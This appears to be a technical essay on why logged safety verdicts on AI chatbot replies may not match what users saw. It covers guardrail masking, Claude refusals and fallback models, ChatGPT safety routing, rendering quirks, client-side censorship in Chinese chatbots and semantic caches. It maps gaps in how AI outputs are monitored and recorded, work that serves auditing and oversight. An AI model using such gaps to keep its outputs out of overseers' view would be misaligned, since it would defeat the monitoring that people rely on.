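A copyright claim over the "Hey Jude" lyrics need not depend on whether anyone finished reading them. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its AI's output, but warns that material its filter flags retroactively may not qualify. A customer who chose the faster mode could therefore lose that protection even though the filter detected the lyrics.

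These distinctions rest mainly on how long text takes to read or copy. An experiment could test them by showing people a reply, retracting it after different intervals, and measuring what they remembered or did. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful, a service that sent a million replies a day would expose users to 100 harmful ones daily, however briefly. To support a claim that an exposure was brief, the company would need to know when the words appeared on the user's screen and when they disappeared.

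## How do rewrite layers separate the checked text from the delivered text?

A late filter can stop a reply or signal the app to remove it, whereas a rewrite layer replaces it with different text. A safety system may therefore check one complete, sensible answer while the user receives another.

Rewrite layers replace a reply with a stock message, mask personal details, correct unsupported claims, switch to another model, or add wording that the deployer wrote. A verdict usually triggers the change, as when a guardrail finds a telephone number and masks it. That verdict applies to the text before the change, and the new text has its own verdict only if some component checks again. The deployer's wording doesn't need a verdict to trigger it, because a company may add a disclaimer to every reply, either before or after the check.

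| Change | What the verdict describes | What may have no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A stock message replaces the reply. | The text before the change | The stock message |
| Tags replace personal details. | The text before the change | The masked reply |
| A component corrects unsupported claims. | The text before the change | The corrected reply |
| Another model answers. | The user's request, or whatever the original model had written | The other model's answer |
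| The deployer adds wording. | The text before the change if the provider checks it, or after it if the deployer checks the finished reply | The added wording |

A stock message is the easiest of these texts to recover because every user gets the same one, but the company has to keep dated copies. In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail that bans heavy metal returns "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." after blocking a question and "Sorry, the model generated an answer that mentioned heavy metal music." after blocking a reply. Customers can also use one message for both, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. In that case, no one can tell from the delivered text alone whether the guardrail blocked the question or the answer.

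When software corrects an answer after it has been checked, the logged verdict may not apply to the answer the user received. Bedrock can compare a model's answer with a source that the developer supplies, and AWS gives the example of a source stating that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. Suppose the model answers "Kyoto", the check marks this "unsupported", and the developer's own software then changes the answer to "Tokyo". The log will still contain the "unsupported" verdict, although the user received a correct answer. A "supported" verdict would be just as misleading if the software had later changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

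The deployer's additions can change the meaning of a reply without altering its words. If a bank's chatbot writes "You can withdraw your savings at any time" and the bank's app adds "Withdrawals in the first year cost £50", a check that ran before the addition did not cover the fee. Deployers can also cut text. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* describes a module for the Drupal website software that replaces any passage between two markers in a streamed reply with a safe message and lets the text on either side through. Because the module detects the markers rather than a kind of harm, a cut is not evidence that the missing passage was harmful.

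Some companies also put a gateway between the model provider and their app. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that holds a streamed reply until the complete text has passed one scan, then sends it all at once. The scan covers the provider's changes, but not anything the app adds later. The configuration doesn't always show what the gateway did. For example, a policy that normally masks a detail blocks the whole request if the detail is in an attached document, because LiteLLM's gateway can't rewrite text there.

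### Bedrock's three actions

Bedrock's guardrails can block text, mask it, or only detect a problem and report it. In detect mode the guardrail doesn't change the text, so its verdict applies to the text both before and after the check. A sample verdict from AWS has "detected: true" for violence, with low confidence, and "action: NONE". At the sample's filter strength, Bedrock would have blocked the text if the customer had chosen blocking.

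Bedrock sets the reply's status to "guardrail_intervened" after either blocking or masking, according to AWS. A log that kept only the status would not show whether the app received a stock message or a usable reply with tags in place of the masked text.

To tell a blocked reply from a masked one, a customer has to turn on the trace, an optional report on what the guardrail did. The trace lists the action as "BLOCKED" or "ANONYMIZED". It also includes the reply as it was before masking and each detail the guardrail found, such as the name "Alice Henderson". An investigator who has both the trace and the delivered reply can see both versions of the text.

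But the trace also contains the details that the customer wanted to hide. AWS advises customers to treat it as sensitive data and not to log it alongside ordinary responses. A company that stores traces separately, with tighter access, can follow this advice and still investigate an incident. A company that never turns tracing on can't tell from the status whether a user received an answer or a refusal. If it kept the delivered text, it would see only tags that don't identify anyone. For example, "Call {NAME}, not {NAME}" could be important advice, but nobody could recover the names without the trace.

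Masking can change the model's input as well as its output. If a tenant writes "Peter Hale is my landlord" and the guardrail masks the prompt, the model receives "{NAME} is my landlord". AWS warns that masking doesn't apply to the input field of Bedrock's invocation log, so the log still contains the tenant's original words. An investigator who relied on that log would wrongly conclude that the model received the landlord's name. The model might also repeat the tag, and the tenant would then see "{NAME}" in a reply that the guardrail had not masked.

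The guardrail also does not check what the model sends to a tool, such as a program that writes files. An email address that Bedrock masked in the reply could therefore still be in a file that the app shows the user.

The trace helps with this problem by counting the characters that the guardrail checked. In the heavy metal example, the guardrail checked 39 of 72. The user's request, "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs.", has 39 characters, and an accompanying instruction, "Only answer with a list of songs.", has 33. The developer had marked only the request for checking, so the verdict almost certainly covers the request alone. But the trace contains only the two totals, so someone without the original text could not tell which 39 characters were checked.

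AWS doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode, so an "ANONYMIZED" entry for a streamed reply means the app did not receive the unmasked details in that reply, even briefly.

### A refusal with no words in it

Anthropic leaves the wording of some refusals to customers whose software uses its Claude models through an API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. The API then sends an ordinary response with the status "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber". If the classifier declines the request before the model has written anything, the part of the response that normally holds the reply is empty.

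The response includes a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The deployer can display it, but Anthropic warns that the wording may change, so a saved category is not enough to recover the text later. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends that developers write their own messages. The only copy of what the user read may therefore be in the deployer's app.

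The category also does not show exactly what caused a refusal. "Cyber" can cover malware or harmless security work, and "frontier_llm" refers to help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Some refusals have no category. An investigator who found only "refusal" could not assume that the user had asked for anything dangerous.

A monitoring system that counts errors will miss these Claude refusals because they arrive with HTTP code 200, which web servers use for success. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a blocked request can instead produce an error with the code "cyber_policy", which for some customers can arrive in the middle of a stream. A company that used both services and searched its logs for errors could find only the OpenAI blocks and wrongly conclude that Claude had refused nothing.

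A Claude model can also refuse in its own words. Anthropic classes this as a standard text response, so it doesn't have the "refusal" status. On the screen, "I can't help with that" looks the same whether Claude or the deployer wrote it. In the record, only the deployer's message follows a "refusal" status, and no model-generated text corresponds to it.

When the classifier acts after the model has started writing, the response can contain part of a reply, which the user may already have read. Anthropic tells developers to treat that text as incomplete and discard it. They must also reset the conversation, because Claude would otherwise keep refusing. Anthropic's sample code does this by emptying the list that holds the conversation's messages. This advice is reasonable for getting the chatbot working again, but if the list is the app's only copy of the conversation, emptying it deletes the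 evidence when someone is most likely to need it.

### One answer from two models

A deployer can have Anthropic's API try a fallback model within the same request instead of showing a refusal. Anthropic calls this server-side fallback. The deployer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose. When a fallback model takes over, the API adds a marker to the response that identifies the model that declined, the model that continued and the category of the refusal.

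If the classifier declines before the model has written anything, the marker comes before the fallback model's answer. If it declines partway through a reply, the result depends on whether the deployer asked for streaming.

In an invented example, a network administrator asks how attackers exploit an old flaw in her company's mail server. Claude Fable 5 begins to answer, the classifier declines partway through, and Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. The table shows the main parts of the two possible records, with each word or full stop counted as one token.

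| Part of the record | Streaming request | Non-streaming request |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the marker | "Attackers look for servers that still run the old version. They then" | None |
| Fallback marker | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, refusal, "cyber" | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, refusal, "cyber" |
| Text after the marker | "send them a harmful command. Installing the update prevents this." | "Install the latest update to close the flaw." |
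| Model named at the top of the response | Fable 5, when the stream opens | Opus 4.8 |
| Output tokens listed for Fable 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Output tokens listed for Opus 4.8 | 12 | 9 |

With streaming, the app has already received Fable 5's text, so the API keeps it and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The administrator gets a single answer generated partly by each model, and the "cyber" verdict applies only to the exchange before the marker. A log that took the model's name from the start of the stream would attribute the whole answer to Fable 5, including the advice Opus 4.8 added.

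Without streaming, the API leaves out Fable 5's words, and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing them. The 13 tokens are still counted in usage.iterations, a list that records each model's attempt for billing. The list shows how much Fable 5 wrote, but not what it wrote. The administrator could not have read the words because the server never sent them to the app.

The same count of 13 tokens therefore accompanies text that the server delivered in one case and text that it withheld in the other. In the non-streaming record, the count is also the only sign that Fable 5 wrote anything before the classifier declined, since it would otherwise be zero. The response's main token total doesn't show this because it covers only the attempt that produced the returned answer.

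### Why a later answer has no marker

If the administrator next asks "How long will the update take?", the API may send the question straight to Opus 4.8. After a fallback, the API stores which model took over for about an hour and can use that model for later requests in the same conversation. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would predictably decline again.

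The answer to this later question has no fallback marker, because the marker records a handover from one model to another and no model declined the question. Anyone who searched the conversation for markers would find only one and might assume that Fable 5 wrote everything else.

Three other details show the switch. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model, and its usage list has no entry for Fable 5. The list does have an entry of the type "fallback_message", which shows that a fallback model ran. The deployer also needs a record of the model it requested, because the response would also name Opus 4.8 if the app had asked for that model.

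Here, a verdict on one exchange determined which model answered a harmless question in another. The effect is temporary, and Anthropic warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time, so an investigator can't assume that Opus 4.8 wrote every answer in the following hour. To recognise the conversation, the API keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier messages, instead of the messages themselves, so that record would not help anyone recover what the user read.

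Logging software can add its own ambiguity. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), renames a Claude refusal "content_filter". Azure uses the same label for a stream its filter has blocked, so a combined log could give different events the same name. Inspect records changes of model more clearly. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it records both the requested model and the one that answered, and it gives a sticky-routed answer an empty list of handovers.

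UK AISI also says the API does not report a refusal's category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the marker. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the feature, which is still in beta. A company that kept the original API response could check whether it includes the category.

All of this depends on server-side fallback. A developer can instead write code that receives the refusal and sends the same request to another model. The API would then return a refusal and, separately, an ordinary answer. Unless the developer's software linked the two, the saved answer would not show that it replaced a refusal.

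### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing a related system in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It would switch to either a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. This kind of routing selects the model before the reply exists, so the safety decision concerns the conversation up to that point, and there may be no rejected reply to recover.

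Turley wrote that the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only if users asked. Even asking may not reveal which model wrote an earlier reply, because the question is a new message that the system can route differently. If a user receives a worrying answer and then types "Which model are you?", the reply may correctly name a model that didn't write that answer.

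OpenAI had been sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it began sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now handled these questions just as well as GPT-5 Thinking. A log entry such as "distress: rerouted" could therefore refer to different models in September and October.

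OpenAI removed GPT-5's general router, which chose between fast and reasoning models, for free users and $5 subscribers about four months after introducing it. The Decoder reported that this also ended distress routing for those users, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, so users can no longer repeat a 2025 conversation there with the same models.

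By May 2026, OpenAI was describing a different approach to distress. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, responding to such conversations itself with help from "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that another model writes and OpenAI keeps for a limited time. The article does not mention switching models, and it is unclear whether paying subscribers still have distress routing.

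The summaries also complicate reconstruction because they can change a reply without appearing in the on-screen conversation. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some contain mistakes. If a mistaken summary led ChatGPT to answer too cautiously, someone who read the conversation after the summary had expired might be unable to explain the answer.

Rerouting is easier to confirm for cybersecurity requests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described how Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users saw a notice of the switch, and the response logs recorded it in the model field. After repeated flags, the system could reroute all of an account's requests, including harmless ones. In late 2026, an OpenAI help page still listed a message telling users that a request had gone to a fallback model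 to reduce cyber-abuse risk.

ChatGPT also runs extra checks on some biological and cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. A reply that passes continues after a delay, and ChatGPT may withhold one that doesn't. An earlier version of the page, which covered Codex and the API, described a button that let users retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promised that the button would not switch models silently. Because the user chooses to switch in that design, an investigator would need a record of the click to tell the user's choice from an automatic reroute.

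### Which text did the verdict judge?

In all these cases, a verdict can be interpreted only if it identifies the exact version of the text that was checked.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot writes "Take two tablets every four hours, Mrs Shah" (version 1). A guardrail masks the name (version 2), and the pharmacy's software then corrects the dose to one tablet (version 3). The log contains three verdicts: "personal details: found", "dose: wrong" and "harm: passed".

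Without version numbers, an investigator might think that Mrs Shah received the wrong dose, or that a harm check had approved the corrected dose. A dose verdict recorded against version 2 would show that the correction came afterwards. The investigator could also tell from a harm verdict on version 1 that the classifier passed the wrong dose, and that no harm check covered the sentence Mrs Shah received.

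Timestamps alone would not solve the problem. The harm check might start reading version 1 at 10:00:01, the dose correction might finish at 10:00:02, and the harm verdict might reach the log at 10:00:03. In a log sorted by time, "passed" would come after version 3 and seem to apply to it.

Configuration records alone cannot identify the version when the route can vary between requests, as it does with Claude's sticky routing. The pharmacy would need to attach the version number to each verdict as the check runs and keep that version's wording.

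## Why can the screen differ from what the server sent?

If the pharmacy keeps the exact wording of the version it sent to Mrs Shah, it has the delivered text, but her phone still has to turn that text into a page. The server sends a string of characters, some of which are layout instructions, and the client processes them. It may drop characters, add its own words, fetch pictures from elsewhere, or remove text when the server sends a command to do so. Two clients, or two versions of the same client, can handle the same string differently.

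### How formatting can change a dose

Most chatbots write in Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to mark layout. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and the client hides the asterisks. John Gruber's original 2004 description of Markdown was ambiguous, and programmers resolved the ambiguities differently. According to CommonMark, a project that has since written a precise specification, users are often surprised when a document looks different on another system. The code-sharing site GitHub follows CommonMark's rules with some additions, such as strikethrough, which puts a line through text between a matching pair of single or double tildes.

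Suppose a server sends the string `Take 1~2 tablets every 4~6 hours`. The tildes mean "to", as they often do in Korean and Japanese.

| Where someone reads the reply | What they get |
|---|---|
| A client that follows only CommonMark's rules | `Take 1~2 tablets every 4~6 hours` |
| A client with GitHub's strikethrough | "Take 12 tablets every 46 hours", with a line through "2 tablets every 4" |
| Text copied from the second client without its formatting | "Take 12 tablets every 46 hours" |

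A patient who ignored the crossed-out words would read "Take 16 hours", which is obviously wrong. The copied text is more misleading because it looks like a complete instruction and no longer has the line through the words, which let the patient see that something was odd. An investigator could easily end up with the copied text, since a program that collects text from web pages may keep only the characters.

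ChatGPT users have reported the same effect. *Tilde (~) sometimes causes unexpected strikethrough in ChatGPT outputs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives a Korean example with the ranges `1~3` and `4~6`. The crossed-out part was "3 or 4", the text between the two tildes, as GitHub's rule would predict. Another post, *ChatGPT Formatting Bug*, describes lines through times of day. Neither post indicates how common the problem is.

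Errors in numbered lists can be harder to notice. Under GitHub's rules, a list starts at the first item's number and counts up by one, regardless of the numbers written on later items. If a model numbers its steps 1, 2 and 4 and then writes "Never skip step 4", the user sees steps 1, 2 and 3, and the warning refers to a step that isn't in the list.

Code blocks can also display wrongly when one contains another. A model usually marks both the start and the end of a block with three backticks, so the client can mistake the end of the inner block for the end of the outer one. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested 16 models on 248 requests from real users and found faults of this kind in 1.97% of 3,798 replies. The study selected requests for Markdown documents likely to contain code, so the rate in everyday conversation is probably lower. In a separate test designed to provoke the fault, 38.0%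 of replies had suitable content but broken blocks.

One of the real users asked for a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 put the whole file in one block, with code examples inside it. Under CommonMark's rules, the end of the first example closes the outer block, and the rest of the file appears as formatted headings and lists instead of raw text. Lee and Kang point out that the page still looks plausible and nothing signals an error. Most of the words stay on the screen, but a program that extracts the first block gets only about half of the presentation.

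A user of Google's developer forum complained in *Output rendering issue* that numbers had disappeared from replies, and blamed the part of the interface that handles mathematical notation. The post doesn't include the text the server sent, so a reader can't tell whether the interface dropped the numbers or the model never wrote them.

### Tags, links and pictures

A reply can contain HTML, the language of web pages, which uses tags written in angle brackets. Some HTML could run harmful code in the user's browser, so clients neutralise it, but in different ways. Streamdown's *Security* describes display software for AI chat that strips dangerous HTML and, by default, also removes tags it doesn't recognise while keeping the text inside them. TanStack's *Security* describes a competing program that shows raw HTML as ordinary characters. If a model left a blank for a clinic to fill in and wrote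 `Ring <number> if the pain gets worse`, Streamdown would treat `<number>` as an unknown tag and display "Ring if the pain gets worse". TanStack's program would display the full sentence, including `<number>`.

An update can change how a client displays the same reply. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, changed its web client to show HTML tags as plain text. This made line breaks and lists inside tables appear as code, so a later change restored their formatting within tables. A reply with a table could therefore look different in three successive versions of the client. To reproduce what a user saw, an investigator would need to know which version was running.

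Deployers can also restrict links to approved sites. In an example from Streamdown, a link to any other site appears as `[blocked]`. A user who sees this might reasonably complain that a safety system blocked part of the answer. The server's safety verdicts would contain no record of the block, because the client replaced the link based on its own list of approved sites.

Pictures are harder to preserve than text. A reply often contains only a picture's address, and the client fetches the picture separately, so saving the full reply doesn't save the picture. The deployer's settings may stop the client from loading it, and whoever runs the site hosting the picture can replace or delete it later.

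Streaming adds a temporary difference because the client has to display links and tables before they have fully arrived. Vercel designed Streamdown partly to handle this, according to the company's *Introducing Streamdown*. Ant Design X, another toolkit for AI chat pages, can replace a half-received link with a placeholder, so the screen briefly shows something that is in neither the delivered text nor the finished reply.

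The user's choices can also change what appears on the screen. A client may hide part of a reply, such as a list of sources, behind a button, so the user sees it only if they click. If the user's browser translates the page, they read sentences that neither the model nor the deployer wrote, while the deployer's copy stays in the original language. If the client reads the reply aloud, it may mispronounce a drug name, and the stored text will not show the error. Some characters are invisible, so a stored reply can also contain text that no user could have seen.

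### Comparing the traffic with the page

The client also has to remove text when the server signals it to. The press reports about DeepSeek's vanishing answers came from people who could see only the screen. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) also recorded the text the server sent. They tested five Chinese chatbots (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) from 9 to 16 March 2025.

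The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times, for 1,200 tests per chatbot and 6,000 in all. For each test, a program opened a new chat, typed the question with realistic pauses between keys, and saved the reply from the web page. Meanwhile, the researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the chatbot's servers. Their published data stores the replies from the traffic and the page in separate fields, so other people can compare them.

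In one test, researchers asked Qwen, "Who is the leader of China?" The server sent a complete 34-word answer that named Xi Jinping and described his position. But the page ended up showing an error message that first reported "an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" and then warned of inappropriate content in the output. Someone with only the traffic might think the user had received an ordinary answer, while someone with only a copy of the page might suspect a network fault.

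The five chatbots handled blocked answers in different ways.

| Chatbot | What reached the device | What the page showed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Most or all of the answer, then an error marked "output" | Sometimes the answer for a moment, then a warning |
| DeepSeek | Most of the answer, then the finish reason "content_filter" | Sometimes the answer for a moment, then a message that the topic was out of scope |
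| Kimi | A less complete answer, then a content-filter signal | Sometimes the answer for a moment, then an error message |
| Doubao | Most of the answer, then a sentence of refusal | A refusal that looked like a normal reply, with a pop-up suggesting another topic |
| Baidu-Chat | The whole answer, with no error | Part of the answer, sometimes only a word or two |

"Most of the answer" is an estimate for DeepSeek and Qwen. Nobody knows how long a blocked answer would have become, so Ablove and colleagues compared the average length of blocked answers with that of answers that finished normally. The averages were fairly close for DeepSeek and Qwen but further apart for Kimi. DeepSeek's blocked answers also varied much more in length than its finished ones, so some blocked answers may have stopped early.

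Baidu-Chat is the clearest example of a page displaying only part of the text that the server delivered. In slides about the study, Ablove and colleagues show both the network traffic and the page for an answer about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution. The traffic contains about 250 words, including passages on education and on how Mao consolidated his power. The page shows only the 28-word opening sentence, which presents the revolution as a move from traditional to modern culture. A user would have read a short and rather favourable answer with no sign that the device had received the rest.

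This happened in 396 of Baidu-Chat's 1,200 tests, or about a third. Because Baidu-Chat sent no error, the researchers had to infer that it had blocked these answers. They ruled out a slow browser because some questions had the same result in every run. This consistency is good evidence against chance delays, but it doesn't show which component cut the text or what Baidu's own logs recorded.

A page can also display words that were never part of the reply. After some sensitive answers, Baidu-Chat left the full text on the screen and added a sentence suggesting a different topic. Browser code produced the same sentence when the chatbot rejected a question, and a log of the model's replies would not contain it. Qwen sometimes briefly showed a warning about sensitive content but left the answer unchanged. A user who remembered only the warning might later say that Qwen had blocked the answer.

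Links to sources could also reach the device without staying on the page. All the chatbots could search the web before answering, and some blocked the exchange after sending the search results. In 121 cases, Kimi's server sent the results, then a signal to remove them, then a content-filter error. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question, so someone reading a copy of the traffic could conclude that a user had been given more than two dozen sources when the finished page showed none.

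### Would the same question produce the same screen?

Blocking was inconsistent between runs. Ablove and colleagues report that of 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in all five runs. The 349 must count each combination of question and chatbot, since there were only 240 questions. The paper's figures for individual chatbots add up to 32 instead of 29, but either number is less than a tenth of the total.

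The chatbots were much more consistent when they rejected a question before answering it. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen rejected the same questions in every run. This is probably because filters react to wording, and the question stayed the same while the model worded its answer differently each time. An answer that almost always included a sensitive name or subject was more likely to be blocked repeatedly. For example, DeepSeek blocked its answer about China's leader in at least four of the five runs in each language.

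This is another reason not to rely on replaying an incident, since an answer that stays on the screen the second time may have been blocked the first time.

Some of the study's other totals are inconsistent. DeepSeek blocked 230 exchanges, including 143 blocked answers. One sentence in the paper lists the 143 as rejected questions, but the paper also gives the share of blocked answers as 62.2%, which matches 143 out of 230. The paper also attributes Baidu-Chat's 396 blocked answers to 82 questions. With five runs each, at least 68 of those questions would have to be blocked every time, but the paper counts only 13. The total of 396 fits the paper's percentages, so the error is probably in the number of questions.

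### What traffic and page copies both miss

The program that saved replies from the page missed text that appeared briefly before an error replaced it. Ablove and colleagues mention this as a reason for recording the traffic too. The traffic showed which words had arrived, but not whether the browser had displayed them before removing them. The delivered text and the final page would be the same whether the user saw all of Qwen's 34-word answer, the first few words or nothing.

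A program can read a page carefully and still miss an answer that the user saw. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about people, collected replies from Gemini's web page while they were still streaming. To avoid saving half a reply, its program read the page up to five times, stopping when two successive readings matched. This is a sensible way to collect finished replies, but if the page had shown an answer and then retracted it, the program could have waited until the error message was stable and saved only that.

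A program that kept every reading, with the time of each, would catch more, but it would still be reading the DOM, the browser's internal description of the page, rather than the picture on the screen. In a comparison of its web and programming interfaces, *Nexus* (2026), a system for running AI agents on different devices, specifies that the browser's timestamps refer to the DOM and not to the moment when the screen changed. A sentence can be in the DOM but below the edge of the window, inside a folded section or not yet drawn. DOM readings can also miss visual details, such as the line through the tablet dose.

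These differences usually last a fraction of a second and don't matter if the reply stays on the screen, but they do if someone claims that a user never saw a retracted sentence. To test that claim, an investigator would need an image of the screen or a client that reported what it had displayed.

Replies collected through the company's API may differ from those users receive on the web page, though the API is simpler to use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They removed the page's formatting before scoring the replies, so rendering is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The page may add hidden instructions to the prompt or use different settings, and the researchers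 could not confirm that both routes reached exactly the same version of each model. Adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap.

The study of the Chinese chatbots can't show how often ordinary users see something different from what a server sent. It covered five services during one week, and the researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship. They tested web pages, so the results may not apply to phone apps. Location seems to have mattered less, since the researchers found the same blocking methods when they tried the same services in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025.

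The products have also changed. According to slides by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models, and Qwen, once available only through a business service, opened to the public. Ablove and colleagues also warn that the chatbots may stop sending text that they then hide. If Baidu-Chat cut its answers on the server instead, the user would see the same 28 words about the Cultural Revolution, but the other 220 or so would no longer appear in the traffic.

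## How can a cache show text that no current safety check covers?

A server can skip the model and send a reply it saved earlier, perhaps for a different person. The user may then see exactly the text the server sent, even though the only safety verdict on it was made on another day, for a different question.

### Which caches show old text?

The word "cached" in a log can mislead, because one common kind of cache, the prompt cache, never shows old text. It stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt, such as standing instructions that thousands of requests share. The model still writes a fresh reply, as Vercel points out, and the cache only saves time and money. Anthropic, for example, charges 90% less for input read from the cache. A bill that lists thousands of cached tokens is therefore not evidence that anyone received an old answer.

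Four other kinds do show old text again.

| Kind of cache | When the user gets a stored reply | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact response cache | The new request is identical to an earlier one. | The deployer or its gateway |
| Semantic cache | The new request resembles an earlier one. | The deployer or its gateway |
| Content delivery network | A server near the user already has a copy. | The network's operator |
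| Copy on the device | The user reopens a conversation. | The client |

Cloudflare's *Caching* describes an exact cache in the company's AI gateway. The gateway calculates a hash from the provider, the model, the login credentials, the full request and the address that receives it, and reuses a reply only when the hash is the same. Changing one character of the request therefore produces a new reply. Deployers can instead replace the hash with a key of their own, and then every request with that key gets the same reply, even if the requests differ.

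A content delivery network keeps copies of web content on servers in many places so that pages load faster. If one of those servers answers a request, the deployer's server may have no record of it. These networks mostly carry files and web pages, but Akamai's *Semantic API Caching* advertises AI caching on the company's network. If a device shows a copy it has stored, the delivery network may have no record either. A phone that shows yesterday's conversation without connecting can display a reply that the deployer has since corrected.

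Users can't easily recognise a stored reply, because some gateways replay it as a stream. API7's *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* (2026) describes a gateway that saves a complete streamed reply and later resends it in the same format. The words appear piece by piece although no model is writing them, so a screen recording would look much like one of a live answer.

### How does a semantic cache choose an answer?

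In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "Can I stop taking my vitamin tablets today?" The model replies, "Yes, you can stop whenever you like." A safety check approves the reply, and the server stores it with the question.

The next day, another customer asks, "Can I stop taking my heart tablets today?" An embedding model turns this question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real vectors often have about a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the vitamin question has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the heart question has (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the software can measure their similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

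0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

The server compares the new question with the stored ones in this way and finds the closest. If the similarity reaches the threshold, it sends the answer stored with that question. API7's default threshold is 0.95, so the second customer would read "Yes, you can stop whenever you like." Suddenly stopping some heart medicines is dangerous. At a threshold of 0.97, the server would pass the question to the model instead.

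Checking the stored reply again might not help, because its seven words are harmless by themselves and a classifier that reads only the reply could pass it both times. The check would have to cover the new question and the stored reply together.

An investigator can't compare similarity scores across products without knowing how each product calculates them. In Microsoft's cache for Azure, lower numbers mean a closer match, and Microsoft suggests a starting threshold of 0.05. On API7's scale, that threshold would let almost anything match. Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* describes a third method, which compares overlapping groups of words instead of vectors. Its loosest setting matches "What's the weather like today?" with "Give me the forecast".

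### How often does the wrong answer come back?

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, each from a different person. If 30% are cache hits, 300,000 people get a stored answer. If 1% of those hits are wrong matches, 3,000 people get an answer to a question they didn't ask. The model never ran for any of them, so a log of the model's replies has no entry for what they read.

Measured error rates can be much higher. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) ran 150,000 search queries and 60,000 chatbot prompts through a semantic cache that started empty. They counted a hit as correct if the benchmark's labels put the old and new questions in the same group. The table scales their rates to 1,000,000 requests.

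| Requests | Threshold | Hits | Hits labelled wrong | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 0.80 | 856,000 | 343,000 | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 281,000 | 46,600 | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 109,000 | 13,700 | 13% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 997,000 | 114,000 | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 728,000 | 51,600 | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 361,000 | 26,800 | 7% |

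For chatbot prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the hits without reducing the share labelled wrong, probably partly because some of the labels were mistaken. When a person checked a sample without seeing the labels, many of the "wrong" matches were the same question with the words reordered, such as "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that 88% of the search hits labelled wrong at 0.97 or above were usable.

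Applying that estimate to the 46,600 errors leaves about 5,600, or 2% of hits. The figure is rough because it depends on one person working from translations and on an AI model that sorted the sample first. Still, it suggests that the pharmacy's 1% is plausible for a strict threshold and far too low for a loose one.

Errors also depend on what people ask. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested 10,000 synthetic prompts that followed a common pattern but differed in details such as the item requested. Every hit from GPTCache, a semantic cache with a single fixed threshold, was wrong. The pharmacy's two questions also follow a common pattern and differ only in the kind of tablet.

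vCache, a system from 2025, learns a separate threshold for each stored answer and tries to keep errors below a target that the deployer sets. With a target of 1% on the chatbot prompts, Xin and Abouelseoud measured errors in 0.02% of requests, but only 1.21% of requests were hits. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) reports about 6.7% for vCache at the same target on the same kind of data, with errors at 49–57% of the limit. The two tests disagree about the hit rate but agree that vCache kept within its target. Both hit rates are low enough to give a company that wants to save money a reason to choose a looser cache.

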